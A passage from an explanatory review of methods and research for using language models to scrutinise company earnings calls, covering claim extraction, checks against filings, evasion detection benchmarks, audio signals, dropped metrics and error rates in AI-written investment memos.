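- The company also had restructuring charges in the same quarter last year, of $20m.
- Management set the earlier revenue guidance of $2.15bn before the acquisition, which it expects to add $60m this year.
- On the previous call, the CFO said how much volumes had grown. On this call, nobody did.

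### Five checks on the invented company

A model, or a person, could use these documents in five steps. The table shows what each step finds.

| Check | Result for the invented company |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate speakers and sections | The CEO calls the margin "strong" in the prepared remarks. An analyst asks about volumes, and the CFO replies. |
| 2. Extract each claim with its figure | Revenue grew 4% to $520m; the adjusted margin was 15%; guidance is now $2.10bn. |
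| 3. Compare each claim with the filing, earlier guidance and the previous call | The adjusted margin was 16% a year ago. Without the acquisition, guidance fell by $110m, not $50m. |
| 4. Match each question to its answer | The CFO did not say whether volumes had fallen. The filing shows that they fell 5%. |
| 5. List what management did not say | Management gave a figure for volumes last quarter but not this quarter. |

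The third check undermines management's account the most. Last year's operating profit was $60m after $20m of charges, so the adjusted profit was $80m, or 16% of revenue. The margin management called "strong" therefore fell, even on management's own measure. The company also had charges in both years, which weakens the case for leaving them out. Without the $60m from the acquisition, the new guidance is $2.04bn, down from $2.15bn.

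With the filing, the critical summary can state that volumes fell, which would be a guess from the transcript alone. But the filing may not be out yet when an investor wants the summary. *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters*, by FutureSearch, a company that forecasts long-term share returns, says quarterly reports appear 30 to 45 days after the quarter ends. A summary written on the day of the call should mark whether volumes fell as an open question.

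### Finding the claims

Separating speakers is easy when a transcript names them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used automatic captions of calls on YouTube, so they had to infer from the wording when the speaker changed. A mistake here affects every later step. If the software attributes an analyst's remark about weak margins to the CFO, the summary will wrongly report that the CFO admitted margins were weak.

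Luo and colleagues developed a format for AI-written investment memos that is also useful for the second check. Their software turns each claim into a record with the original wording, the company, the period, the type of claim and any numbers. Depending on the type, it then recalculates growth rates, compares guidance with the official outlook, or searches the text for support when a claim gives a cause.

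Language models have difficulty extracting claims from long documents. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 50 filings by companies about to list their shares. Human annotators had marked 5,066 forward-looking claims in the filings. The model that found the most claims found 83% of them, but for every model, more than four in five of the passages it picked out did not match a marked claim. When given a marked claim, the models assigned it to the right topic 57 to 77% of the time.

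Some of the extra passages may have been reasonable choices, because the researchers kept only claims that at least two of three annotators had marked. The filings also averaged about 208,000 tokens, roughly 20 times the length of an earnings call, so extraction from a call should be easier. It is still worth reading the list of claims before relying on any checks of it.

### Comparing claims with filings and later results

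Two figures can conflict only if they measure the same thing. Luo and colleagues' software checks that the company, period, metric, accounting basis, scope and units match before it accepts a passage as evidence. A mismatch does not count as a contradiction. For example, the invented company's official margin of 9% doesn't refute its adjusted margin of 15%. The adjusted margin should be compared with last year's adjusted margin, which was 16%.

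Promises need later documents. Kannan and colleagues had people follow 1,000 of the claims into later filings and decide what had happened:

- The company had delivered on 36.9% of the claims and partially delivered on 29.6%.
- It had not delivered on 3.1%, and had reversed course on 0.7%.
- The evidence could not settle the remaining 29.7%.

Under their rules, missing evidence does not show that a company failed to deliver, and nobody may call a promise broken before its deadline.

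Eight models then labelled the same claims, and agreed with people on only 18 to 44% of them. Always answering "delivered" would have agreed with people on 37%. The models had no common bias. Gemma 4 labelled 51% of the claims as delivered, while GPT-6 Luna labelled 21% as delivered and most often answered that it could not tell.

These scores probably understate what a good system could do with an earnings call. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and some failed to answer in the required format. They also saw at most eight passages per claim, so the search may have caused some errors. The researchers chose filings that contained letters from founders or chief executives, which are full of aspirations that are harder to check than a revenue forecast with a date.

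### Matching questions to answers

Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, built the largest test of whether models can recognise an evasive answer on an earnings call. It uses three labels:

- **Direct:** the answer fully addresses the core of the question.
- **Intermediate:** the answer is related, but avoids the specific request.
- **Fully evasive:** the executive ignores the question, refuses to answer or changes the subject.

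The CFO's reply about customer engagement falls near the boundary between the last two, depending on how closely engagement relates to volumes.

The data comes from 22.7 million question-and-answer pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the training examples independently. Where their labels differed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which was better. This produced 84,000 training examples. A separate test set contains 1,000 examples with human labels. A second person relabelled 100 of the test examples and agreed on 89. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate label.

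Ma and colleagues then trained a small model, Eva-4B, on the examples. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The overall score is the average of the three labels' F1 scores.

| Model | Fully evasive | Intermediate | Direct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 92.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
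| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 80.9 |

The differences between the top three models are too small to matter on 1,000 examples. All four models recognise outright refusals well but are worse at judging partial answers.

In about 79 of its 152 errors (52%), Eva-4B labelled a direct answer as intermediate. Direct answers make up a third of the test set, so the model mislabelled roughly 24% of them this way. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about five of 20 direct answers on a real call. Cautious wording usually triggered the error. When an analyst asked whether something was still expected, an executive said "We do expect it to occur soon", and Eva-4B treated "soon" as evasion.

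Eva-4B also made the opposite mistake. When an analyst asked for a number and an executive listed specific actions instead, the model tended to label the answer direct, while people labelled it intermediate. A prompt could reduce this error by having the model first state what kind of answer the question requires, such as a number, a date or a yes or no.

Models also differ in how strict they are. When they voted on the disputed examples, Opus 4.5 chose "direct" 53% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57% of the time. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that when newer models from OpenAI and Google ranked calls by how clearly management answered, their rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. But each model's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.1 with an older measure based on phrases typical of non-answers, and it is not clear whether the models or the older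 measure is more accurate.

An EvasionBench score measures how well a model predicts human labels, not what happens to the company afterwards. In *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025) used GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to search 107,564 exchanges on the calls of S&P 500 companies for non-responses. Calls with more non-responses were followed by larger errors in analysts' forecasts and more disagreement between analysts.

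When Liang and Carrasco Kind separated the kinds of non-response, only direct refusals had this association. Those are the easiest to detect, so the study gives little evidence that finding subtler evasion would help an investor. The flags also varied between models and between runs. GPT-4 flagged 23.3% more conversations than Llama 3.3, and when the researchers repeated the test 100 times, the results matched in 76% of cases for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama.

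### Adding the sound of the call

Chen and Zhang tested whether a recording contains warning signs that the text lacks. They studied 1,039 calls, 212 of which preceded a notice that the company would file a report late. The notice had to come within 24 months. They made predictions in two ways:

1. A language model read up to eight exchanges from each call and answered 45 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the manager gave a number or changed the metric.
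2. Moshi, a speech model trained on conversation, converted the audio into numerical representations, and a small network learned to predict late filings from them.

The researchers scored both methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen call followed by a late filing gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that was not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The text checklist scored 0.55 and the audio scored 0.90, though it averaged about 0.85 over repeated training runs. Adding the checklist to the audio did not improve the main result.

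When the researchers swapped recordings between calls, the audio score fell to chance, so the signal is specific to each call. But it may not indicate evasiveness, because the length of the call alone scored 0.71, and a recording may also reflect the company's size or the quality of its equipment. No one labelled the answers as evasive or direct, so the low score for the text could mean either that the checklist failed to detect evasion or that the evasion it detected had little to do with late filings.

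Chen and Zhang do not report a false-alarm rate, and readers cannot work one out from the AUROC, which only measures how well the calls are ranked. The number of false alarms depends on where a user sets the threshold for a warning. About a fifth of the calls in the sample preceded a late filing. If that share is lower among ordinary companies, a larger proportion of the warnings would be false.

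### Flagging unusual calls

In July 2024, Fortune reported that AI was getting better at detecting suspicious comments on earnings calls. The article, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *CEOs beware*, was based on a working paper by Beckmeyer, Filippou and colleagues, in *Unusual Financial Communication*. They used GPT-4 Turbo to examine Q&A sessions of S&P 500 companies from 2015 onwards. Klement reproduces the prompts, which work in three steps:

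1. The model reads a Q&A session and classifies it as usual or unusual, with a reason if it is unusual.
2. It sorts all the reasons into categories. This produced 25, covering the behaviour of executives, the behaviour of analysts, the content and technical problems.
3. It reads each session again and decides whether it is unusual in each category.

The most common flags were for long answers and detailed discussion of non-financial topics. Some were more specific. On one call, an executive said an acquisition's costs were higher than usual, and a colleague then said they were what the company had expected.

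Share prices reacted negatively to unusual calls, and more so when the model flagged more categories. LeCompte, in *ChatGPT Interpretation of Firm Earnings Calls*, notes that the researchers measured this reaction from the day before the call to the day after. This finding therefore does not show that the flags predict later returns. Bad company results could also have caused both the price fall and the awkward exchanges.

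The researchers validated the flags against share prices and trading volume, which cannot show how many were false alarms. In conference slides discussing *Unusual Financial Communication*, Li (2024) noted that the model called sessions unusual very often and might be responding to the risks of the company or industry, to terminology, or to a manager's well-known personal style. Li suggested measuring surprise instead, so that an executive who always gives long answers would be flagged only after a change.

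### Tracking what has disappeared

Comparing a call with the same company's earlier calls makes it possible to measure some omissions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Alpha*, track "moving targets", a term from Cohen and Nguyen (2024) for managers' habit of changing which metrics they emphasise. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the metrics in a call and in the call for the same quarter a year earlier. A second model then measures how similar each old metric is to its closest match in the new call. The score is:

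moving targets = 1 − (1/N) × Σ S

N is the number of old metrics. S is 1 for a metric that is still present (similarity of 0.6 or more), 0 for one that has gone (0.4 or less), and rises linearly in between.

Suppose the invented company mentioned revenue growth, adjusted margin, volumes and free cash flow a year ago. Their closest matches now have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30, so S is 1, 1, 0.25 and 0. The score is 1 − 2.25/4, or about 0.44. The closest match for volumes might be "customer engagement", which the formula would count as a quarter of a match even though it is no substitute.

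Choi and colleagues applied this to companies in the S&P 100 from 2010 to 2024. The 20% of companies that had dropped the most metrics earned 0.41 percentage points less per month than the 20% that had dropped the fewest. With an older word-matching method, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The evidence that the score predicts returns is mixed. In a second test, which controlled for each company's size, valuation and past returns, the score had no statistically significant relationship with the next month's return. The researchers chose the 0.4 and 0.6 thresholds partly because they predicted returns well, which can make a result look better than it would on new data. A metric can also disappear for innocent reasons, such as the sale of a division. These limitations make the score more useful for raising questions than for drawing conclusions.

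### What FutureSearch's summaries missed

FutureSearch used language models to summarise the earnings releases of all S&P 500 companies, then compared the summaries with its own forecasts. It reports that the models favoured CEO quotes, vision statements and product launches, which were rarely helpful, and left out duller but more helpful details. Among the 50 most relevant releases, 34 contained an important divergence between parts of the business, and 27 contained something revealing in how management constructed its guidance. For example, Centene, a health insurer, stopped giving numerical guidance altogether, which a summary limited to new figures could leave out.

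FutureSearch's *How to Analyze Earnings Calls with LLMs* describes similar problems with calls. One example is Palantir, a software company whose US commercial business grew 93% while its international commercial business shrank 3%. FutureSearch therefore asks the model specific questions, such as which numbers were not in the press release, where results diverge within the company, and what management admits is not working.

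For releases, FutureSearch also supplies the previous release and the latest filings, and asks which metrics have disappeared from the guidance. It tells the model to ignore year-on-year growth unless there is context, such as whether the company made an acquisition. On the invented call, this would stop a summary from presenting the 4% growth without the $30m. FutureSearch also removes a lot of spin by ignoring most CEO quotes, except where the tone has changed.

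This advice is useful, but it comes from practice rather than a controlled test. Neither article reports how often the models missed each kind of detail, and "relevant" means relevant to FutureSearch's own forecasts. At least two of the examples look misattributed. In one, Tesla, a carmaker, gives guidance that excludes Chinese revenue from restricted AI chips. In another, American Electric Power, a utility, expects to ship a customer's $10bn of orders in a single quarter. Checking that a claim and its source concern the same company should catch such mistakes.

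### Validating AI-written investment memos

A model may add its own errors when it writes up the notes from these checks. Luo and colleagues measured such errors in their 1,440 memos, which covered 30 companies over 12 quarters. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the company documents the AI system had used. It labelled each claim as verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted or not applicable, and used "refuted" only for direct contradictions.

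| System | Refuted claims | Memos with at least one | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.5 |

A low error rate per claim can still affect many memos, because each memo contains about 50 to 60 claims. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

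chance of an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors are independent, the chance that a memo contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the error rate per claim and n is the number of claims. With an error rate of 1% and 50 claims, the chance is about 39.5%. The formula would give 68% for Codex, but the actual figure was 37% because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos.

Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, so most of the flagged errors are real. The paper gives no such figure for errors the software missed. It describes an audit of "verified" claims, but the published text has unfilled placeholders where the results should be.

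An investment professional who read some of the memos found four kinds of mistake: the wrong period, the wrong value or direction, a figure from the wrong place in the right document, and confusion between two financial concepts. The Codex memo on Home Depot, which wrongly described comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", also seems to mix periods. It gives net sales of $39.7bn for the quarter but $52.8bn for building materials alone, which must cover a longer period.

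Luo and colleagues compare their task with the Earnings Reviewer, an agent in Anthropic's published collection of reference tools for financial services. The agent reads an earnings call and filings, updates a financial model and drafts a note. Anthropic describes the output as "staged for human sign-off". According to Luo and colleagues, the collection has general quality checks for presentations and spreadsheets but no systematic way to check each claim against the company's documents, so accuracy depends on the person who reviews the note.

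Luo and colleagues propose a tool to fill that gap, so they have a reason to stress it, and they do not report an error rate for Anthropic's agent. Still, human sign-off is a weak safeguard if reviewers don't know where to look, and a memo that doesn't mark its uncertain parts gives them little help. Luo and colleagues cite research in which accounting professionals concentrated on the parts of AI output that the system had marked as uncertain.

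### Why supported claims can still mislead

The Home Depot memo shows why checking claims cannot replace critical analysis. It described the quarter as "constructive" and reported that sales had grown 14.1%. That figure was correct, but comparable sales, which usually leave out recent acquisitions and new stores, had grown only 0.8%. The checking software caught the memo's false statement that the company had not disclosed the lower figure. If the memo had left out comparable sales entirely, the software would have had no claim about them to check.

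Luo and colleagues' software also cannot directly check words like "strong". It labels such content "not applicable" and does not count it as an error. It gave this label to between 8% and 19% of claims, depending on the system that made them. Yet Matera found that such wording can raise analysts' predicted forecasts.

Checking the echoing summary's figures against the filing wouldn't help either, because they would all match. To check for framing, a reviewer has to start from the filing, find the figures that change the meaning of each headline claim, and see whether the summary includes them. In the invented case, those are the acquisition, last year's adjusted margin and the fall in volumes.

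### When scepticism goes too far

A model told to look for problems may report some that don't exist. It might treat an executive's ordinary caution as evasion, or suggest that the invented company's restructuring charges hide something worse. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens when a model is told to be sceptical of an earnings call. The nearest figure is for Eva-4B's false flags, but Eva-4B is a trained classifier, not a general model following a sceptical prompt.

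Tests in other fields suggest that the rate of false alarms varies widely between models. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested whether models could find faults in database queries. Of 15 correct queries, one version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 47% as faulty and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33%. DeepSeek's own reasoning service flagged none of them and still found 67 of the 75 real faults, so it did not avoid false alarms by being lenient. The sample is tiny and the models are old.

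Prompts meant to correct a model's excessive suspicion can fail. In a small trial, *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested four such prompts on 33 genuine articles that GPT-5.2 had called fake. No prompt corrected more than three of them. Each prompt also changed the model's answer from real to fake on three to eight other articles, and the overall result was worse every time. Some of the model's mistakes seemed to come from a bias against entertainment news as a genre. A prompt that describes earnings calls as spin could bias a model against them in the same way.

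Counting invented concerns is difficult because a concern that nobody else raised may still be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which describes a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers, examined 100 of the system's criticisms that matched nothing on a reference list. It judged that 67 were not errors, because they were either correct but too specific or plausible but unrecorded. The paper was assessing its own system, so the true share may be lower. A test on earnings calls would have the same problem if it counted every concern missing from analysts' reports as invented.

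A prompt can at least allow the model to answer "cannot tell" or "no concern found" instead of voicing suspicion, and require a passage and a figure for every concern it raises. On the day of the invented call, "cannot tell" would be the right answer about volumes. Management may have a legitimate reason for refusing to answer a question, so the summary should report the refusal without guessing at the motive.
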